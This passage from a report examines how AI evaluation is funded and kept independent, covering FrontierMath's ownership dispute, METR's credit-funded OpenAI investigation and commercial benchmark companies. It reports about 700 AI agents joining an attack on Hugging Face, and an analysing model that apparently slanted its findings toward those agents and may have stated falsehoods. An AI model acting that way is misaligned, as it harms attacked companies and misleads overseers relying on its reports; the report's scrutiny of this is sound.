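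Neither programme exists to test these companies' models, so the contributions don't directly compromise the AI Security Institute's evaluations. But the British government could lose the contributions if it falls out with companies whose models it tests.

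## What happens when AI developers pay for the tests?

AI developers support outside evaluation by commissioning benchmarks, hiring evaluators to test particular models, and giving evaluators free API credits. Who controls the test items, the answers and the results depends on the arrangement.

A developer that commissions a benchmark usually owns it. The developer can run the test on its own models as often as it likes, and the contract determines whether anyone else may see the items. An evaluator hired to test one model can use items it already has and keep the answers private, so the contract mainly affects what the evaluator may publish. A developer that gives an evaluator free credits gets no claim on the items. The evaluator can publish whatever it finds about a public model, but if the developer also provides unreleased models or internal records, it can attach conditions to them.

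| Arrangement | Who owns the items | Who sees the answers | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned benchmark | Usually the developer | The developer, apart from any holdout set | Depends on the contract |
| Paid test of one model | Often the evaluator | The evaluator, if it uses its own items | Depends on the contract |
| Free API credits | The evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator, unless it also gets private access with conditions |

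Even a private test isn't completely hidden from the developer. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, though it can withhold the answers.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI provided the money and some technical help. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

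Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch didn't yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

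In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. More than 60 people had contributed, and they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to the complaint, most believed only Epoch would use them. Others in the discussion suspected that some contributors would have refused to work for an AI company, or would have wanted more money, since people often accept lower fees from a nonprofit.

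Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But in a fuller account published later that month, Epoch said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it had told some of them but not others.

Epoch's first statements about the holdout set were also confusing. Besiroglu wrote that a separate set of problems, which OpenAI had not seen, would let Epoch check results independently, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing that set. The fuller account then described a planned set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its o3 score, Epoch had no finished holdout set to check it with.

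### Disclosure, access and scores

Critics combined three separate questions: whether Epoch and OpenAI had hidden their relationship, whether OpenAI's access gave it an advantage, and whether its score was wrong. Only the first has a clear answer.

Disclosure failed, and both organisations share the blame. OpenAI withheld permission to disclose its involvement at the launch, when readers were forming their first opinion of the benchmark. Epoch AI had agreed to that condition, and it told many of its contributors less than the contract allowed. It has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its website offers some evidence that it has kept the promise. Epoch AI tells mathematicians on the web page for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, that OpenAI is paying for the work and has access to all but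 a held-out set. The current benchmark page carries a similar notice.

It is harder to tell whether access gave OpenAI an advantage, because access can help even without training on the problems. A company with a hard test and its answers can test every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. A rival gets much less guidance if Epoch tests only its finished models. The safeguard Besiroglu described was a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the problems, which might not cover this kind of tuning.

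Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to FrontierMath when training o3, but had received no answer when *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* was published. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, later wrote that the company hadn't used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after Epoch launched the benchmark, but outsiders can't check it.

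The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the planned holdout set would be a sham. Once OpenAI has the questions, it can find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, just as Epoch can. The cost would not stop it, since ten hours per problem at $75 an hour comes to $37,500 for all 50. Romer also objected that other developers couldn't get the same questions without OpenAI's consent.

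Epoch partly fixed this in Tier 4 by withholding from OpenAI both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI still has all the questions and lacks only some of the solutions. The table shows results for two later OpenAI models, which can be used to look for an advantage. The GPT-5 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro results come from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

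| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, at least once in two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Both models did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had held back, which is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −4 to +25 points, so an advantage large enough to matter could easily go unnoticed.

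The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. A fairer check would compare these gaps with those for a Google or Anthropic model, whose developer had no access to either group of solutions. If that model's score fell by as much on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, difficulty would be the likely explanation. The evidence can't settle what happened with o3, but it makes a large and lasting advantage from access less likely.

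The third complaint was that o3's score was wrong. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December and that the set of problems had changed since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold or more computing power. OpenAI's test may have covered 180 problems, and Epoch's covered 290.

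The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set included all the earlier ones. If o3 had solved a quarter of the earlier 180 problems, or 45, and none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 16% on the larger set. Some of the difference must then come from the model, the scaffold or the computing power. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's testing and 11% in Epoch's. The two gaps suggest that how OpenAI ran the test made a big difference.

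Memorised answers are a poor explanation for the gap. If the released o3 had memorised solutions during training, it should have done well on those problems in Epoch's test too. So there is no good evidence that OpenAI's 25.2% was false. It was still misleading to anyone who took it as a forecast of what the released model would do in an ordinary test. (The errors that Epoch corrected in 2026 are a separate matter, since they affected every company's models.)

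Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objected mainly to how OpenAI had presented the result. He told Fortune that the presentation made the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. Romer argued that in a market where the early leader can win everything, an inflated claim only has to be believed for a while. Four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and Epoch's result. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch did test the released model and published a score less than half of the one OpenAI, its client, had announced.

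### Epoch's later contracts

Publishing that score didn't end the relationship. Epoch AI keeps a public list of its paid work, which includes the following projects for AI developers:

- for OpenAI, developing FrontierMath in 2024/25, then a data audit of the benchmark and a verifier for *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in 2026
- for Google DeepMind, a joint report in 2024/25, model evaluations in 2025, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026
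- for xAI, model evaluations in 2025
- for Anthropic, a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024

Epoch may leave work worth less than $30,000 out of its disclosures, and it gives no prices for the rest. Readers can therefore see who its clients are but not how much money it would lose if one left. Donations from Coefficient Giving probably matter far more to its budget than client work does, but a contract could still be important to the team that works on it.

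Under a 2026 contract, Google DeepMind paid Epoch to test a Google system on problems that OpenAI owns. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI lets it run the test and publish the result, but Google can't inspect the questions to see whether they are fair. Google has to trust Epoch, which has a financial relationship with both companies.

OpenAI was also paying for an audit of a test on which its own models compete. A developer in that position could use the corrections to remove questions that its models often get wrong. The corrections hardly changed the ranking of models, so a large bias towards OpenAI is unlikely, though a small one would be hard to detect.

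*Open Problems* avoids the worst problem with access because nobody has the answers yet, so a sponsor can't get them in advance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board also reviews each problem for its interest to mathematicians. OpenAI could still use far more computing power on these problems than its rivals do, but if one of its models solved one, the result would be new mathematics no matter who paid for the verifier. This approach works only for subjects where software can recognise a correct answer that no person has found yet.

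Besides editorial independence, Epoch looks for work it can release publicly, with exceptions such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise AI companies. Any profit goes back into its mission, mainly to subsidise its public research.

The pricing rule makes sense, but it also gives Epoch an incentive to please its clients. A contract that earns more pays for more public research, so Epoch would lose more by annoying the client. Epoch's o3 result is a good sign that it will publish unwelcome scores anyway, but one case can't show how it would behave if a much larger share of its income were at stake.

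### Charging for evaluations

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and other risks, thinks evaluators should be paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market price, as evaluators in more established industries do. Apollo doesn't accept work where the payment depends on the outcome. Outside its contracts, it doesn't accept grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

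An evaluator paid a fixed fee doesn't earn more by passing a model. But it will probably want the developer's next contract, and the developer can hire someone else. Rules about individual payments can't remove that pressure, which comes from letting developers choose their own evaluators. Having many clients would help, since losing one would do less damage. There are few leading AI developers, though, so an evaluator that specialises in frontier models can't have many clients.

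One advantage of a fee is that donors, journalists and the evaluator's own staff can easily recognize the potential conflict of interest when a company pays its evaluator. Free credits serve some of the same purposes as money, but they are easier to overlook.

### METR's free credits

METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff but accepts free computing. It uses "significant free tokens" for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. In an earlier fundraising post, METR listed this free access among the conflicting incentives it faces. Its assessments must disclose any conflicts of interest that it couldn't remove.

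Such credits can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine an incident in which its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, which is ten times the HAL team's original bill.

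METR needed the credits because it had about 1,300 records of agents' work to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people couldn't read them in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model's analysis often favored the agents whose records it was reading, and couldn't rule out that the analysis contained deliberate falsehoods.

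Stan (2026) also noted this overlap in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. California's legislature had just passed a bill requiring the state to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. If the scheme goes ahead, officials may have to decide whether an organisation is independent when its main research tool comes from the company it is investigating.

OpenAI also controlled much of what METR could see and say. It set the dates the investigation covered. It could remove any information that wasn't already public, except METR's description of the general scope and terms of its work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had used more than 100. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

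METR was unusually open about how these arrangements affected its report. It wrote that it knew throughout that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it. Even if METR softened the report, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. They describe about 700 of its agents joining an attack on another company.

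The original plan was for the investigators to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The extra visits improved the investigation, but they also meant that its quality depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another company might have stopped after the first two days. One critic online blamed OpenAI's conditions rather than METR, and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations after serious incidents.

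### How credits create dependence

An evaluator with free credits from a developer can plan experiments that it could not afford at full price. The credits cost the developer much less than the evaluator would pay to replace them, because the developer bears only the cost of the computing while the evaluator would pay the list price. The developer can therefore withdraw the credits at little expense to itself, and the evaluator understands, even without a threat, that it would then have to find the money or cancel the work.

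A theft gives some idea of how much free computing METR is used to. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to its account with one developer and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own experiments use so many tokens. It wasn't paying for the credits, so no natural spending ceiling stopped the thief, and it couldn't set a limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Several AI companies read its account before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording in response.

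Credits can also affect which models an evaluator studies, because they make the donor's models cheaper to study. Companies that give more credits could therefore receive more scrutiny than those that give fewer, whereas the usual worry is that sponsors receive too little. A company could also offer credits only for the models it expects to do well.

More money would solve only part of this problem. Paying for the $400,000 of credits itself would have taken about 2.4% of METR's $17 million share of the funding for Canary, which it could probably have afforded once but not routinely. Money alone wouldn't have given METR access to the agents' private records. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safeguards that had been blocking the analysis. A grant for API credits could remove most of an academic group's dependence on developers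 if it tests public models, but an investigator working inside a company depends more seriously on access.

METR published an estimate of the credits it used in the OpenAI investigation, but describes its overall use only as "significant". If METR also published the value, at list prices, of the credits it uses from each company each year, readers could compare the credits with its donations and judge how much of its work would stop without the credits.

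## Can benchmark builders live on commercial revenue?

Some benchmark companies now earn substantial income from customers. Anyone can download a public benchmark, so these companies charge for private tests, detailed data or advice, and publish rankings for free. Other companies sell expert-written tasks to AI developers, who use most of them for training.

### Selling tests and data

Arena, known as LMArena until January 2026, has the largest published revenue of the ranking companies. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes from these "battles" into a public leaderboard. In September 2025 it launched its first paid product, which offers developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's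 users, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts they use.

Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That is about $8.3 million a month, multiplied by twelve. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income isn't recurring, because customers pay only for what they use, so it could fall sharply in a period with few new models. Even so, the annual rate is four times what Open Philanthropy awarded in its first call for benchmarks.

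Arena also gets its data from volunteers, who have cast more than 82 million votes by its count. If each vote took a minute and Arena paid $15 an hour, the votes would have cost $20.5 million. Arena's real saving is smaller because it pays for the models that visitors use for free.

Artificial Analysis relies more on subscriptions. Its founders describe two main groups of customers in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Businesses subscribe to reports on questions such as whether to lease chips or pay someone else to host a model. AI companies pay for private benchmarking. Artificial Analysis also sells detailed data on the price and performance of hundreds of models, though its website is free.

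The firm doesn't publish its revenue. According to a job listing on Standout, it has more than 30 staff and has received $3.5 million in total investment. Thirty people at $150,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, so if the listing is right, customers must be paying for much of the work. The firm needs that income because testing has become expensive. The founders paid for the first tests themselves, spending hundreds of dollars across all the models. A single run of the firm's Intelligence Index can now cost almost $10,000, and the founders say they spend well above the published figures because they repeat the tests.

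Vals AI sells private tests to companies choosing a model. It also publishes free model rankings for work such as finance, law and software, using mostly private test sets. Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations* explains that customers then pay for tests on their own data, with scoring criteria for their field and human reviewers. Sacra's *Vals AI* puts the company's total funding at $45 million, including $40 million raised in August 2026. Vals hasn't published its revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether sales cover its costs.

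Customer revenue is better suited than a one-off grant to keeping benchmarks up to date, because a company that ranks new models with an outdated test will eventually lose business. In May 2026, Vals replaced its CorpFin benchmark, which no longer separated the models well, with one that tests how well they build spreadsheets. This example comes from *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an essay by staff at Vals's lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz.

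| Company | What it sells | Main customers | Latest public figures | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Evaluations based on users' votes | AI developers, other businesses | Over $100 million annualised revenue, $450 million raised | Leaderboard, use of models, some data |
| Artificial Analysis | Reports, data, private benchmarks | Businesses, AI companies | $3.5 million raised | Main rankings |
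| Vals AI | Tests on customers' own data | Businesses choosing models | $45 million raised | Rankings, sample questions, some software |
| Mercor | Experts' work, charged by the hour | AI developers | $2 billion annualised revenue | Some benchmarks |

### Spending investors' money first

LMArena announced $100 million of investment in May 2025, four months before it had a product to sell. It raised another $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October round valued the company at $3.1 billion, 31 times its annualised revenue in June. Investors who pay that much expect Arena to become far larger, so just covering the cost of a good leaderboard won't satisfy them.

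Yupp, a very similar company founded in 2024, also let people use AI models for free and sold evaluations based on their feedback. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI developers, but closed on 31 March 2026 because too few customers wanted the product, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). A large user base may attract investors, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will pay for the users' feedback.

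Smaller companies depend on the same few buyers. Design Arena has about ten employees and raised $7.9 million in August 2026. Sacra reports that most of its revenue comes from a small number of large customers, including leading AI developers that pay for private evaluations. If one of them did this work itself, Design Arena could lose much of its income.

### The market for training tasks

The biggest commercial demand for test-like tasks comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. An RL environment consists of a task, an automatic grader, and the software the model needs to attempt the task. The 100 coding tasks in the imaginary benchmark would qualify as RL environments, so a developer could use them either to measure a model or to train it.

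For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell these environments. They heard the following prices:

- Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.
- A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.
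- A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.
- Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a licence that lets the seller supply other developers too.

These figures are recollections from around the start of 2026, and sellers may be more likely to remember their better contracts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives $20,000 as a common price for a simpler copy of a website and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. It counts more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

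Suppliers of expert labour have much higher revenues. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts Mercor's at an annualised $2 billion in June 2026, 20 times Arena's, although Mercor has to pay its experts out of that.

Developers pay so much partly because a bad task wastes computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, consider a model that makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying a worse task. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

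The price range Barber and Denain heard a few months later was mostly lower. Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they benefit if developers accept the argument. They price the computing at what customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, reasoning that the developer could have sold it. This overstates the cost if the chips would otherwise have been idle. But their basic point holds even if the computing costs less, since a developer that spends $500 of computing on a task still has good reason to pay for quality.

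An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training tasks were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. This is one person's guess about one company, and it counts requests rather than money, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the whole market. It fits with the other interviews, in which training was the main use.

### Competition for the same people

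Public benchmarks have to compete for experts with companies that can pay more, especially for specialists who already earn a premium. Kourabi and Patel note that developers hire the same sort of experts for training tasks as for benchmarks like GDPval. For example, an accountant who can write a hard spreadsheet task and explain how to grade it can give it to a public benchmark or sell it for training.

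Sacra reports that Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs. The budget for 300 expert-level questions includes 3,840 hours for reviews, the human baseline and later repairs, which cost $288,000 at $75 an hour. At $200 an hour, they would cost $768,000. The whole benchmark, including 20% overhead, would then cost about $1.38 million instead of $803,400, even if the writers' fees stayed the same.

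Ordinary experts may not be the scarcest people, though. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee thought the best people for the job were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". So training companies want the project leads that benchmarks most need. Tamay Besiroglu, who was Epoch AI's associate director during the FrontierMath dispute, co-wrote the Mechanize argument. I wouldn't conclude much from one career move, but a university would struggle to match the pay these companies offer.

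The two uses also favour somewhat different tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted training tasks that models solve in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. A benchmark also needs some tasks that no model can solve yet. Benchmark builders may therefore face less competition from training buyers for the hardest tasks, at least until models start to solve them.

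A company that publishes a task also gives up most of what a developer would pay for it. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that it could license for $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. A developer might pay $400,000 to $500,000 for exclusive use of them, but nobody will pay for exclusive use of tasks that are already online.

Companies still publish benchmarks because they work as advertising. Sacra argues that businesses buy private tests from Vals only if they trust its methods, and that the public benchmarks create this trust. Mercor contributed to APEX-Agents, and Scale AI contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. One extra training contract could pay for much of a public benchmark, so the training market can subsidise public tests as well as compete with them.

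A company that subsidizes its benchmark by selling training tasks benefits when models do badly on it, because low scores give developers a reason to buy. A developer that buys similar tasks from the company will probably do better on the benchmark than a rival that doesn't, even if none of the actual test items are in its training data.

### When the ranked companies are customers

Arena and Artificial Analysis both sell services to developers whose models they rank. *Investing in Vals* compares independent AI testing to the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P, which it presents as a solution to the problem of sellers grading themselves. But those agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because they charge the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

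Artificial Analysis says nobody can pay to appear in its public rankings or to get a better result. A developer could still give the firm private access to a better model than the one it sells, so the firm opens accounts that the developer can't recognise and runs the tests again. Its founders call this a "mystery shopper policy" and say no developer has objected, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

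This is a sensible check on developers, but the founders didn't say how often it had found a difference. It also can't detect bias in the firm's own decisions, such as which tests to include in its index. Investors could also put pressure on the firm. Standout's listing includes Nat Friedman, whom it links to Meta, and Adam D'Angelo, whom it links to OpenAI, among the firm's backers. The firm ranks both companies' models.

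*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers led by the AI developer Cohere, found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private models on Arena's leaderboard in one month. Developers didn't have to publish all the results, so they could release the version that did best. The researchers had a stake in the matter. Willison records that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their own model to users less often than proprietary ones.

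Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if the models are equally good. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The luckiest of 27 identical models would, on average, appear about 3 points better than it is. Arena disputed parts of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, explaining that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users.

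Arena did accept that there was a problem with Meta's Llama 4 entry. Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters, without making this clear enough. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review, added the ordinary version of the model and changed its rules.

Both cases show that a developer can gain an advantage on a leaderboard without paying for it, and that Arena's earlier safeguards were too weak to prevent this. They aren't evidence that anyone bought a higher rank, because they date from before Arena had a paid product.

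Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, fix part of the problem. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes should reduce the effect of a lucky test, although the preliminary score may get most of the publicity. Arena also publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work.

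Developers can still test several versions of a model privately and withhold the results. Arena gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. A developer that can afford more testing therefore learns more about the people whose votes decide the ranking, even if Arena counts every vote fairly. Some of what it learns will make the model more useful to everyone, but some may only make it more appealing to Arena's voters. Arena promises flexible prices for nonprofits and for developers of open-weight models, which should narrow the gap in access.

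The conflict is smaller when the customer is choosing a model rather than selling one. A bank that pays Vals to test models on its own documents loses money if the results are wrong, so it wants an accurate test. A developer paying for help with a launch also wants to know its model's weaknesses, but would rather the public ranking didn't show them. None of the three ranking companies publishes how much of its revenue comes from each kind of customer.

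## How does spending on evaluation compare with spending on training?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) spent about $40,000 on its first round of tests, which is 0.04% of a $100 million training run. Hugging Face likewise concludes that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Evaluation costs far less than training in both comparisons, but the 0.04% figure is only a rough guide because it compares the cost of testing nine models with the cost of training one. HAL spent about $4,400 per model, or 0.004% of the training run. The $100 million training price is also out of date.

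### What training costs now

A final training run produces the model a company releases. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026, the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The record cost roughly doubled each year, at the low end of the 2.0- to 3.1-fold annual growth that Epoch AI had estimated for the period since 2016.

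Companies spend much more on the work that leads up to the final training run, such as trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release, than on the run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing bill in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Evaluation spending is therefore four to ten times larger as a percentage of the final run's cost than as a percentage of all research computing.

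OpenAI's total research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annual rate of that spending at close to $40 billion. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026.

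The 2026 totals include the cost of serving customers, so the research share is a guess. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Epoch AI, so research took about 60% of the total. The share may be lower now, because Anthropic has many more customers. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If research takes 30% to 60% of a total of $40 billion to $50 billion, a leading developer spends $12 billion to $30 billion a year on research computing.

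The broadest comparison is with all investment in AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion this year, and Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Much of this spending pays for data centres that will serve ordinary customers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of training. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases would be an even worse guide, because they stretch over about two decades, according to Rijo.

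### Counting each dollar once

Nobody seems to publish a total for independent evaluation, but the main payers' budgets give a rough range. If half of the UK institute's £60 million (about $80 million) and half of CAISI's $10 million go to evaluation, adding the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on agent benchmarks in 2024 gives a low estimate of $70 million a year. A high estimate of about $260 million includes all of the UK institute's budget, $15 million for CAISI, the whole EU tender, and the $157 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical safety research in 2025. Most of that $157 million probably paid for other research, which leaves some room for the donors and governments missing from the sum.

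An estimate of evaluation spending can easily count the same money several times. Princeton University lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes as HAL's funders, and thanks OpenAI and Google for API credits. Adding up Coefficient Giving's grants, Princeton's research budget and HAL's testing bill could count one dollar three times. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant. The estimate therefore leaves out Redwood's budget. It also leaves out METR's, because METR gets some of its money from the UK institute. Developers' payments to firms such as Arena count as part of the developers' own spending.

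Training costs can also be counted twice. OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, so adding OpenAI's spending to Microsoft's spending on data centres would count the cost of some computers twice.

The table shows each kind of evaluation spending as a fraction of each kind of training or investment spending. The cost of building a benchmark ranges from $803,400, the budget for 300 expert questions, to $2.9 million, the amount of FutureHouse's grant.

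| Evaluation spending | Share of one final run ($200 million–$1 billion) | Share of one leading developer's yearly research computing ($12–30 billion) | Share of yearly AI investment ($700 billion–$1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's share of HAL, $4,400 | 0.0004–0.002% | 0.00001–0.00004% | Under 0.000001% |
| Building one benchmark, $0.8–2.9 million | 0.08–1.5% | 0.003–0.02% | 0.0001–0.0004% |
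| All independent evaluation for a year, $70–260 million | 7–130% | 0.2–2.2% | 0.007–0.04% |
| Independent evaluation plus developers' own | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Evaluation spending can look large or negligible depending on which cell of the table is used. The 130% figure compares a year of everyone's spending on testing with the cost of training a single model. The comparison with research computing is fairer because both amounts cover a year, but the testing figure includes many developers and the computing figure only one. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of AI computing, so the share for the whole industry must be lower than 0.2–2.2%.

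Independent evaluation budgets are also small compared with what AI companies spend on computing and marketing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on computing in about 18 hours as the UK institute's entire annual budget. OpenAI spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). That is more than 20 times the high estimate for all independent evaluation.

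### What developers spend on their own tests

The largest gap in the data is in the bottom row of the table. Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing their own models, and Denain and Wu found that they rarely disclose how they divide their computing. Developers do describe many of their tests. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported a behavioural audit of 3,200 sessions. Those sessions would cost about $5,900 at HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, or about $182,000 at $57 each, the average for a failed AutoformBench run. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who designed the audit and interpreted the results.

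The closest published figure to evaluation's share of spending is Anthropic's estimate for safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the 6% estimate covers the week of 13–20 July 2026, when AI-led research and development used about 12%. If Anthropic's research computing costs $12 billion to $24 billion a year, 6% would be roughly $700 million to $1.4 billion, several times the cost of all the independent evaluation in the world.

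The 6% covers more than evaluation, because safety work includes research on how to make models behave well, which may use most of that share. Anthropic may also count ordinary tests of coding or mathematics as capability research, in which case the 6% leaves them out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. The figure also covers only one week, and one big training run could change it a lot.

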